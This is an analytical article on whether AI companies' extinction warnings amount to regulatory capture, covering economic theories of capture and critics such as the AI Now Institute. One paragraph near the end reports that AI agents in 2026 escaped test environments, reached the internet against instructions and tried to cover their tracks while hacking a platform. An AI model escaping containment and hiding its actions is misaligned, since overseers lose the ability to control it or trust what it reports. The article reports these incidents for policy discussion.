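# Regulatory capture and agenda-setting by technology companies in AI safety debates

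## The charge against the AI companies, and what would prove it

Leaders of the largest AI companies have warned for several years that their technology could cause a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction, while continuing to build and sell it. Critics argue that these warnings help the companies by making their scientists and executives look like the natural authorities on AI policy, drawing attention away from damage that binding rules could address now, and persuading investors that the product must be extraordinarily powerful. Many of these critics call the result regulatory capture, a term from economics and political science for policy that serves an industry at the public's expense.

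In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote the same weekend that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", though he did not mean that it should stop, according to ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Three weeks later, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta told the New York City Council that their systems were already improving people's daily lives. Izaguirre (2026) reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that former employees at the same hearing described a reckless culture inside the firms.

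The idea that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, is much older than the AI companies. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans. The dispute is over what happens to policy when the people with the most to gain from AI are among those who repeat the idea most prominently.

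### Two warnings from 2023

The argument took its present shape in the spring of 2023, around two short public texts. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human existence, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a week earlier, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. Early signatories listed by The Decoder included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic about language models. Three researchers at Google's DeepMind laboratory also signed.

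The second text appeared on May 30. In a single sentence, its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized it and hosts it as the *Statement on AI Risk*. This time the heads of three leading AI companies signed: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and Ted Lieu, a sitting member of Congress. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organizers noted that Meta's leaders had not signed and wrote that harms people already feel must be addressed.

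The March letter and the May statement differ in what they asked of AI companies, though critics often treat them as one campaign. The letter listed demands, several of them expensive for the companies: new regulatory authorities, tracking of large computing facilities, outside audits, and legal liability for harm. It also said that decisions about the future of civilization "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The statement made no demands, so an executive could sign it without accepting any particular rule. That makes it better evidence for anyone who suspects that the warnings cost the companies nothing.

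Objections to both came quickly, and some of the most persistent have come from the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization founded in 2017 that studies the social consequences of AI and the industry behind it. It is funded by foundation grants and takes no corporate money. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West co-direct it, and Heidy Khlaaf is its chief AI scientist. In a comment on the pause letter that the institute republished, Myers West complained that attention to hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". By "here and now", such critics mean present harms, the damage AI systems already do through discrimination, surveillance, fraud or worse working conditions. The institute has not softened its criticism since. In November 2026, Khlaaf distinguished real concerns about AI safety from "unsubstantiated extinction claims",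 according to the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*.

### What regulatory capture is

The most careful definition of regulatory capture in the AI literature comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, who drew it from earlier social science before interviewing policy experts. It requires both that a policy outcome go against the public interest and that the outcome result from industry's influence on policymakers. "Policymakers" includes legislators, courts and White House staff as well as regulatory agencies. "Outcome" covers the text of a rule, how officials enforce it, and the design of the institutions in charge, including whether an agency has the money to do its work.

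Each part of the definition excludes some cases. If a legislature writes a bad AI law through haste or ignorance, with no help from companies, that isn't capture, even if companies profit from the law. Nor is it capture when companies lobby hard for a rule that leaves the public better off. Wei and colleagues go further and call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable, since regulators need technical knowledge that firms hold. A count of meetings or lobbyists therefore cannot establish capture by itself, because it can help show that companies influenced a policy but not that the policy left the public worse off.

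The first half is harder because it needs a standard for the public interest, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will apply different standards. Suppose a government licensed only three companies to train the most capable models. Someone who thinks extinction talk is marketing would see a clear case of capture, while someone who thinks extinction is likely might consider the policy prudent but could still ask why those three companies were chosen. Part of the disagreement about capture is therefore about the risk itself, which evidence about lobbying won't settle. Wei and colleagues declined to say which outcomes "properly" count because they consider the goals of AI regulation contested and sometimes conflicting.

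Sincerity matters less than the public argument suggests, because the definition concerns effects and does not require bad faith. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who made an early and complete version of the charge in Undark magazine in 2023, wrote that most of the signatories he knew were genuinely concerned. He thought the warnings would serve the industry anyway. Even a cynical leaked memo would not prove the charge unless some policy had changed as a result, and proof that Altman or Amodei is sincere would not disprove it.

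### One word for opposite complaints

Capture can make rules too strict or too weak. In entry-barrier capture, established firms win strict rules that keep smaller competitors out. This is the classic case, which the economist George Stigler made famous in 1971. In corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened, delayed, left unenforced or never made. A single law can do both if it requires too little of the leading firms but still too much of a newcomer. The usual remedies conflict, however, because people worried about entry barriers tend to want fewer or lighter rules, while people worried about corrosion tend to want more rules and stronger enforcement.

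In the autumn of 2026, critics used the same phrase for both. In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson gave an example of capture by exclusion, the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which in forty years never approved a new major airline (a "trunk carrier"). Trump administration officials made a similar complaint when AI companies sought an exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together. The officials called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

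Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, also spoke of "regulatory capture" that autumn but meant nearly the reverse. In an interview in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), she accused the companies of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to escape liability under existing laws. Erickson's example is of a regulator that shut newcomers out, whereas Gebru objects to firms that avoid regulators altogether. Anyone who makes both charges against the same policy at the same time needs to explain how both can be true.

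A third columnist, Carney (2026), argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that "capture" is the wrong word because it implies an independent regulator that industry later takes over, whereas here big business is "the father of the regulations". The point about sequence is fair, but the two-part definition already counts influence over a legislature before any agency exists as capture, just as it counts influence over the agency afterward.

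Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies and investors who would themselves gain from lighter rules. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, found a similar pattern in rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, where interest groups were more likely to call a rule captured when they had not got their way.

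People can distrust the companies and still take the danger seriously. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, argues in the group's *Statement* (2026) that the industry cannot regulate itself, that its technology is dangerous, and that governments should impose strict rules to address both past and future harm.

### Agenda-setting and framing

Much of the charge concerns what happens before any rule exists. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that studies of power had looked only at who wins open decisions, and that power also lies in choosing which questions get decided at all. A Salt Lake Community College textbook presents this idea as the second dimension of power. Agenda-setting means putting issues on the agenda or keeping them off it. For example, a landlord might let tenants vote freely on a new hallway color and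 accept the result, but never let the rent come up for discussion.

Framing means presenting an issue so that some causes, harms and remedies stand out more than others. If a tenant complains about the rent and the landlord talks only about the price of heating oil, the rent is on the agenda but the landlord's profit is not discussed. Wei and colleagues include framing in their definition of agenda-setting. Separating the two is useful for AI, because a company could fail to keep discrimination off a legislature's agenda and still get legislators to see it as a technical defect that better engineering will fix.

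Agenda-setting is hard to prove. When nobody discusses an issue, there is no vote and often no document to examine, and there is usually an innocent explanation for the silence. A researcher needs a comparison, such as the same legislature before and after a warning, or similar readers who saw different news.

### From plausible to proven

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complained that observers blame capture for almost any regulatory failure, as critics on both left and right did after the 2008 financial crisis. Their main cautionary example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to gradually adopt the railroads' views and shield them from harsher laws. Scholars have since quoted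 the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted they would.

An AI executive's warning is weaker evidence of capture than Olney's letter, because Olney described the benefit he expected. Correlation between what an industry wants and what regulators do doesn't prove capture either. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, note that generations of researchers have found such matches and still had great difficulty demonstrating capture. Companies sometimes want what the public wants, and sometimes they get their way for unrelated reasons.

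The charge against the AI companies raises three separate questions: whether they influence policy, whether they do so by talking about danger, and whether the outcome harms the public. Most of what is new in the charge concerns the second question, which comes down to three claims about what talk of danger does.

**Talk of catastrophe changes who counts as an expert.** Calo wrote that treating AI as an existential threat "only elevates the status of the people closest to AI". This would work through what political scientists call cultural capture, in which officials favor the views of people they see as socially or intellectually above them, or as part of their own circle. Records would support the claim if they showed that company people gained witness seats, advisory posts and press quotations after the warnings, at the expense of outside researchers, and gained more than they did on AI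 topics where nobody mentions catastrophe. The comparison with other topics is essential because firms know things about their own models that no outsider knows, so governments would consult them in any case. The claim would be weaker if the warnings mostly raised the standing of people outside the companies. Hinton and Bengio are university professors, and Jacob Coxon, who told the New York council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, was a little-known engineer at Anthropic until he quit.

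Critics also charge that warnings about extinction weaken the case for regulation. Calo argued that money and attention are finite, so concern about a distant extinction takes both away from present harms. He also predicted that action against extinction risk would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. Experiments can test his argument by measuring whether people who read about extinction then care less about biased or intrusive systems, or want fewer binding rules. Either result would support the argument, while steady or rising concern about both kinds of harm would weaken it. Testing the prediction requires legislative histories. They would support Calo if they showed that lawmakers dropped a binding duty in favor of voluntary promises and gave catastrophic risk as their reason. A law that imposed binding duties on the companies over their objections,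 and whose sponsors relied on the warnings, would be evidence against him.

Erickson, however, might count the same law as evidence for the charge if its duties fell hardest on small firms. Weak rules after a warning would fit the corrosive version of the charge, and strict rules would fit the entry-barrier version. A critic who accepts either result as confirmation has made a claim that nothing could refute, so critics need to choose a version before the evidence comes in.

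**It encourages investment.** "Doomsaying is great marketing," as Calo puts it. The argument is that a machine that could end civilization must be worth owning, and that any business or government without one risks falling behind. The best evidence would be investors citing the danger as a reason for their confidence, or funding companies that warn while passing over comparable companies that do not. Meta, whose leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, is one such company. Falling valuations after a warning would count against the claim, as would investors who talk only about revenue and products. Timing alone proves little, because warnings and product launches tend to come together. The pause letter, for example, came a week after GPT-4. Even a proven effect on investment would not establish capture unless someone traced the money into lobbying or elections, and from there to a rule that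 left the public worse off.

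## How safety rules could serve the companies they regulate

Companies usually complain about regulation. The best-known explanation of why one would ask for it comes from George Stigler of the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler began with the power to coerce, which governments have and companies don't. A government can tax, forbid and license. An industry with political influence might ask for cash, but Stigler thought it would usually prefer limits on new competitors.

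His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices for petroleum products. By his figures, a subsidy of $2.5 billion would have suited the refiners equally well if they had not had to share it with every newcomer to the business. The quota kept the benefit among existing refiners.

Voters put up with this because each of them loses so little. A loss of $5 billion spread over some 200 million Americans comes to about $25 each, and few people will study oil policy to save $25. A refiner with millions at stake will study it and pay for lobbyists and campaigns. Politicians who refuse such favors make determined enemies and win few friends. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that small groups organize more easily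 than large, scattered ones.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railroads mostly hauled freight over long distances and so had less to fear, and where the roads were good. The railroads' influence was obvious in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. But organized farmers pushed the limits up, and the condition of the roads, a public concern, also affected them. A second test, on when states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations, gave much weaker results, which Stigler called "not robust".

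Stigler nevertheless concluded that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", and a later essay in ProMarket lists this overclaiming as the first weakness of his article. His colleague Sam Peltzman preferred a milder version, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favor large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts his examples, which are the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective, which big companies can bear more easily, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to close or sell. The milder version fits AI better, because few people on any side think AI safety rules could have no public benefit.

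### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler explained why a whole industry might want regulation. But AI companies compete with one another, so their critics also have to explain why one company would want a rule that binds it too. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) offers an explanation. A company that cuts prices to drive out competitors loses money until they give up. If it can raise their costs instead, it can charge more or take their customers immediately, even if every competitor survives. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

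Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that accept its price. Suppose a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) by ΔMC, and the dominant firm's average cost by ΔAC. The small firms produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost, which happens when

ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

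where ε is how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, εₛ is how strongly the small firms' output responds to the price, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. If customers will pay almost anything, the right-hand side is close to 1, and the dominant firm gains from nearly any rule that costs its rivals more per unit than it costs the firm itself. If customers leave at the slightest increase, the right-hand side is close to 0 and the strategy fails.

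Customers normally lose when costs and prices go up, but Salop and Scheffman allow that a strategy that raises both can still benefit customers if it also makes the product worth enough to them. An AI safety rule might do that by making the products more trustworthy. Such a rule could enrich the leading companies without being regulatory capture.

### One rule, three companies

Many of the duties in AI safety proposals, such as writing a safety plan or hiring an auditor, cost roughly the same however many customers a company has. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that economists had concentrated on costs that vary with output. A fixed cost does not make the next unit more expensive to produce, so it gives a small firm no direct reason to raise its price. But it can make the whole business unprofitable and drive the firm out, or deter a new firm from starting.

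A hypothetical rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year. The figure is not an estimate of any real law's cost.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost if firms under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $10 billion | 0.2% of revenue | 0.2% of revenue |
| Mid-sized challenger | $500 million | 4% of revenue | 4% of revenue |
| Entrant | $40 million | 50% of revenue | nothing |

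Suppose a safety rule costs every company $20 million a year. With no exemption, a large incumbent would hardly notice the cost, while an entrant with $40 million in revenue would have to spend half of it on compliance. The incumbent might reasonably pay $20 million a year to be rid of such competitors. If lawmakers exempt companies with revenue under $500 million, the threshold in New York's RAISE Act, the advantage reverses because the entrant pays nothing and the incumbent still pays $20 million.

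The exemption does less for the mid-sized challenger, which spends twenty times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as the incumbent does and may be the more serious competitor. It also gives a company with revenue of $499 million a reason to stay that size. A legislature could reduce the jump in costs at the threshold by phasing in the duties as companies grow.

Stigler would have expected this kind of exemption. He observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and that regulators usually treat them generously. Under the oil quota, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day and the largest only 3.8%.

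Which companies a threshold covers depends on what it measures. Ball (2025), a policy researcher, estimates in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that any given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. A threshold based on a model's characteristics may therefore cover only the largest developers when a law passes and much smaller ones a few years later, including some that cannot afford to comply. Ball prefers to regulate the companies at the frontier rather than individual models.

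A large developer can also benefit by shifting the cost of safety onto its customers. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, badly designed minimum requirements can lower overall safety because the first company spends less on safety and relies on the work the law requires of the second. Other rules improve safety and leave both companies better off, so a company's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is bad.

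### Bootleggers and Baptists

Lawmakers still need a reason they can give in public, and protecting the largest companies is not an acceptable one. While reviewing proposed federal regulations in the late 1970s, the American economist Bruce Yandle met industry representatives who worried that he might get rid of costly rules. His 1983 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, which gave lawmakers a public reason to support them, and bootleggers liked them because they shut down the legal competition for a day.

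The two groups need not meet or even like each other. Yandle argues in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that both are necessary, because the moral campaign gives politicians a respectable reason to act and the interested companies supply money and organization. The companies care about the details of a rule rather than the broad principle that motivates the campaigners. The US Clean Air Act of 1977, for example, required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because the rule took away the main advantage of their western competitors, whose coal was cleaner.

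Yandle also listed signs that such an alliance may exist, including rules that prescribe a particular technology, set stricter standards for new producers than for old ones, or exempt existing facilities. An AI law could do any of these, for example by requiring the safety tests that one company already runs, or by requiring a license for new models but not for those already on sale.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere but argues that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied alone. That goes too far, because sincere advocates can also fight over the details, and a law they wrote to bind the largest companies could look very different from one those companies wrote for themselves.

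The comparison is also awkward because the head of an AI company who warns of extinction plays both the Baptist and the bootlegger. Yandle saw a similar case in the late 1990s, when American corn growers defended an ethanol subsidy by pointing to global warming. He described such cases as bootleggers in "Baptist costumes". An AI executive may be feigning concern, or may sincerely believe the warning and also stand to profit, and the theory predicts much the same lobbying in either case.

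### Weak rules and quieter influence

Companies can gain from weakening rules as well as from strict ones. Carpenter and Moss thought that scholars had paid too little attention to corrosive capture, the weakening of rules. The incentive for it is simpler than the incentive to support strict rules, because a company that avoids a requirement costing $20 million saves that money whatever happens to its rivals. Large and small firms both save money when rules are weakened, so they have a shared interest in it, whereas strict rules would divide them.

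*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes privacy tools, bias controls, evaluations and alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems behave as intended) as "mechanisms of legal influence". A company with a technical fix can argue that lawmakers need not intervene, or that it already complies. This argument will sometimes be right, so regulators have to check whether the fix works.

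It is hard to tell whether a safety rule serves the company it regulates when that company holds most of the evidence. The law professor Wendy Wagner described a form of information capture in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and the law sets no limit on how much a company may send. Companies can therefore submit more technical material than an agency can digest, and public-interest groups with small staffs drop out of the process.

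Withholding information from regulators can be as effective as flooding them with it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that demanding very strong evidence before regulating can make that evidence harder to collect. If only a disclosure law would reveal how often a model fails dangerously, a legislature that wants to know the failure rate before passing the law may wait indefinitely.

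In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), James Kwak, another law professor, argued that identity, status and social ties could explain why American financial regulators were so sympathetic to banks before 2008, even if the banks had not bribed them. These influences matter most when a question is technical and the public interest is hard to determine, because officials who cannot assess an argument rely on their opinion of the person making it. Anyone trying to estimate the chance that a future AI system will escape human control faces the same difficulty.

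### Why AI may be especially exposed

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf applied much of this theory to AI in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025). According to Dickinson's summary in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Metcalf thinks the field is unusually vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. R Street adds public fear as a factor, because it makes lawmakers eager to act and makes self-interested proposals easier to justify on moral grounds.

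Dickinson, a law professor, argues that agencies struggle to hire people who understand the technology, and that even experts cannot see from outside how companies use it and what compromises they make. Officials then ask the companies for advice, and the companies may recommend their own internal practices as the standard for everyone. Competitors that build their systems differently, or have less money, will find that standard harder to meet. Dickinson expects such rules to entrench the leading companies and suppress competition.

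Safety could suffer along with competition. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of incentives in AI regulation, warns that regulators who depend on industry may come to share its view of which risks matter. Their rules could then be worse than none, because the appearance of oversight discourages governments from acting when action is most needed.

Metcalf considers one remedy called a regulatory market, in which the government sets goals and private regulators compete to supervise AI companies on its behalf. *Both eyes open* argues that many competing regulators would be harder to capture than one public agency, but does not model the claim. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early proposal for such a market, warns that two or three AI companies may be too few customers to support real competition, and that private regulators that want the companies' business may help them cheat.

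Ball's version would let developers volunteer for private oversight in return for protection from lawsuits when customers misuse their products. It includes safeguards against a race to the lowest standard. But protection from lawsuits is the sort of benefit companies lobby for, so a remedy for entry-barrier capture could become a means of corrosive capture. Dickinson would rather leave most disputes to the courts and to general laws on fraud and injury, which no single industry wrote. That limits the opportunity for capture, but it offers compensation only after a catastrophe, when there may be nobody left to pay or receive it.

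Metcalf's worry about concentrated resources is also open to the objection that training a frontier model is so expensive that most newcomers could not attempt it under any rules. If a competitive model cost $1 billion to train, the $20 million duty in the earlier example would add 2%, which would probably not deter investors willing to risk the billion. Leading companies would then gain little from the rule, because it would exclude few competitors that training costs had not already kept out.

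R Street's account of the market, by contrast, suggests that companies have a motive to seek protection. Leadership has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by around 80% since 2023. The objection is therefore strongest for rules that cover only the most expensive models, and weaker for rules that also reach companies a year behind, which can offer similar capabilities for a fraction of the original cost.

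Regulators need some information that only developers have, so the information gap does not always count against the companies. A regulator can reduce but not eliminate its dependence on them by employing its own experts, giving outside researchers access to models, and asking rival companies the same questions.

### What the theory leaves open

Economic theory can identify when companies would benefit from capture, but a motive does not show that anyone acted on it or succeeded. R Street concludes only that capture "may be a rational strategy" for the leading companies. Yandle wrote that once people learn his theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. He meant this as a point in the theory's favor, but it is also a reason for caution, since nearly every law has both a moral argument behind it and a company that benefits.

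Stigler's account also depends on the people who lose from regulation being scattered. He expected losers who could organize to resist, and found that states with a lot of livestock were slower to license veterinarians, whose main customers were farmers. Strict AI rules would impose costs on other technology companies and on investors, who can afford lobbyists. The theory gives no strong reason to expect the companies that favor such rules to defeat these opponents.

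A company's reaction to an exemption for small firms may suggest why it supports a rule. In the worked example, an incumbent that wanted to keep competitors out would support the $20 million rule and lose interest once lawmakers exempted small firms. A company that still supported the rule after the exemption would have a motive other than protection from startups, perhaps safety, its reputation, or heading off a stricter law.

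## The critics' argument that warnings of danger serve the industry, and the replies

Whichever rules the AI companies want, the AI Now Institute has argued since 2023 that warnings of extinction help them get their way. It has never published the argument as a list, but its essays, interviews and reports support this reconstruction:

1. AI systems already do serious harm, and what AI companies really fear is regulation of that harm.
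2. Warnings of extinction describe abilities that AI systems lack, and so make the technology look more powerful than it is.
3. The appearance of power brings the companies money and government support.
4. The warnings draw attention, and with it accountability, away from the present.
5. They let the people who build AI decide what is safe and how much risk everyone else should bear.
6. The warnings therefore strengthen the companies, whatever the speakers intend, and governments should regulate present harms instead of adopting the industry's view of the danger.

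The arguments about money, attention and authority each independently support the conclusion that the warnings serve the industry. Even if the warnings had never attracted any investment, AI Now could still object that they let companies decide what is safe. The claim that executives exaggerate the danger bears on whether they mislead lawmakers. If AI is as dangerous as the executives say, they have not misled a legislature that acts on their warnings, even if they profit from what it does.

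### Harm today and the fear of regulation

Few people dispute the harms that critics say AI already causes. In a late 2023 essay for The Atlantic, *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, Myers West and Kak pointed to algorithms that wrongly denied people health coverage or kept them in custody, the Israeli military's use of AI to select targets in Gaza, and hiring software that supposedly reads emotions. According to the AI Now Institute, when the pause letter appeared in March 2023, Myers West complained that it overlooked the likely dominance of Google and Microsoft and the threat to creative workers' jobs.

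Kak's claim about the companies' motives is more open to doubt. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Isn’t Omnipotent. It’s Janky*, she says that talk of futuristic risks distracts people from regulation today, which is what "really scares these companies". But warning of extinction is an odd way to avoid regulation, because it can prompt calls for stricter rules. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the country had a strict safety regime, as Leigh Phillips recounts in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). A requirement to test hiring software for bias would cost a frontier developer far less than such a ban and pause.

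A critic can answer that the companies expect such bills to fail, and the companies may be right. But they are then relying on lawmakers to believe the warning enough to be impressed without acting on it, which is risky.

### Exaggeration and "criti-hype"

The AI Now Institute makes its fullest case that the warnings are exaggerated in *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report on the industry's power. One chapter, *The AGI Mythology*, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people at most kinds of mental work. The term dates from 1997, when researchers wanted a contrast with narrow, rule-based programs. OpenAI and others took it up in the 2010s, and its meaning has stayed loose enough that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft could define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Without an agreed definition, it is hard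 to show that a company is far from building AGI.

The chapter treats extinction warnings and sales talk as two versions of the same story, in which AI is supremely capable. OpenAI used both when it introduced itself in 2015, writing that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine the damage it could do. The chapter counters with an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence survey of nearly 500 researchers, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

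Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that wildly exaggerates a technology's power and so benefits the companies selling it. Phillips calls the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna perhaps the most vocal critics of AI on these grounds. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) describes AI as little more than elaborate autocomplete. The British writer Richard Seymour went further in September 2026 and called AI risk "100 percent bullshit", a public relations game the industry had played for over a decade.

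Phillips has some sympathy for the critics. Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and earlier predictions of doom, from overpopulation to black holes in a particle accelerator, came to nothing. But Phillips points out that there is a wolf in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Past false alarms are a reason to demand good evidence for the next warning, not to assume that it is false too. Phillips also counts the Y2K computer bug as a false alarm, but that example is doubtful because programmers spent years fixing the faulty code, and a warning that people act on in time can look like a false alarm afterward.

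Whether a warning is criti-hype depends on what the technology can do, so critics can't settle that question by applying the label. The survey in AI Now's chapter doesn't settle it either, because it recorded what researchers expected in early 2025 and asked about AGI, and a system could do great damage while falling well short of AGI. In 2026, by Phillips's account, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet against their instructions, worked together, and tried to cover their tracks while hacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own models had escaped during tests. These incidents don't show that extinction is likely, but "elaborate autocomplete" is a poor description of programs that can do this.

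In October 2026, Boyan Milanov, a research scientist at the AI Now Institute, responded to rogue behavior by AI systems by blaming the companies for failing to follow standard cybersecurity practice, according to a summary on the institute's *Press* page. This is a better response than denying the behavior. A company can be negligent about a system that is also dangerous, so Milanov's explanation supports strict regulation of the companies without claiming that the technology is weak.

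The rest of *Artificial Power* also depends little on the claim of exaggeration. The AI Now Institute says its case against concentrating power in a few companies holds "whether or not the technology even works well". If AI becomes as powerful as the executives predict, the objection to letting so few companies control it gets stronger.

### Money and the arms race

The claim about money concerns both private investors and governments. The AI Now Institute holds that the promise of AGI keeps investors paying for data centers, and in 2024 it published a separate report by the journalist Brian Merchant on how AI companies use the term AGI in their marketing. It also argues that warnings about dangerous AI encourage the United States to keep the technology from China, which leads to export controls and government support for American firms. The chapter compares this with the Strategic Computing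 Initiative of the 1980s, which the Reagan administration justified partly by fear of Japan. The program spent $1 billion and failed to meet its own goals.

In the AI Now Institute's *Big Tech enters the war business*, Khlaaf calls the companies' talk of national security "simply a cover" for gaining more power and funding. A company that presents itself as essential to a struggle with China can describe any demand for accountability as a threat to the national interest.

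Fear of China and fear of extinction usually support opposite policies. People who want to beat China to AGI want to go faster, whereas the pause letter called for everyone to stop. A company can try to combine the two fears by arguing that because the technology is deadly, a responsible American firm must build it first. Critics have good reason to object to that argument, but less reason to attribute it to everyone who warns of extinction, since many of those people reject the race altogether.

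### Attention and accountability

Myers West told The Verge that people like Altman "position accountability right out into the future" (quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*). She wanted to discuss faulty predictive policing, racially biased facial recognition and misinformation instead. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) adds data centers and AI weapons to the subjects that people neglect when they argue over whether AI will bring apocalypse or redemption. AI Now also argues that if the only choice is whether to speed AI up or slow it down, nobody asks nurses whether their hospital should use it at all.

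In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the German group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) traces the history behind the argument. The account begins in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies used a different method, shifting attention from current harms to potential ones. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril adds that within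 months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

Official language did change soon after the warnings. But ChatGPT also appeared between the 2021 documents and the speech, and it could have changed what officials worried about without any strategy by executives. Von der Leyen's praise for voluntary rules doesn't show that fear of extinction led her to prefer them. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have found a plot and thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

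Kayser-Bril also observes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. This comparison can support either the critics or their opponents. If companies in a truly dangerous business thought that admitting the danger would ruin them, AI executives who volunteer it either see a benefit that nuclear executives missed or believe what they are saying.

Attention to one harm need not reduce attention to another. A person who reads about escaped AI agents may trust AI companies less and become more willing to restrict facial recognition. Outside audits, incident reports and legal liability would help with biased systems as well as with those that might escape. Concerns about different harms are most likely to compete for things in fixed supply, such as witness seats at a hearing or the staff of a small agency.

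Warnings of extinction don't seem to have distracted the public from present harms. In September 2026, more than three years after the extinction statement, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a backlash that had until then centered on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers. But legislators may have reacted differently, and the public might have complained about present harms even more without the warnings. Only a comparison could show whether they would have, so researchers have run experiments.

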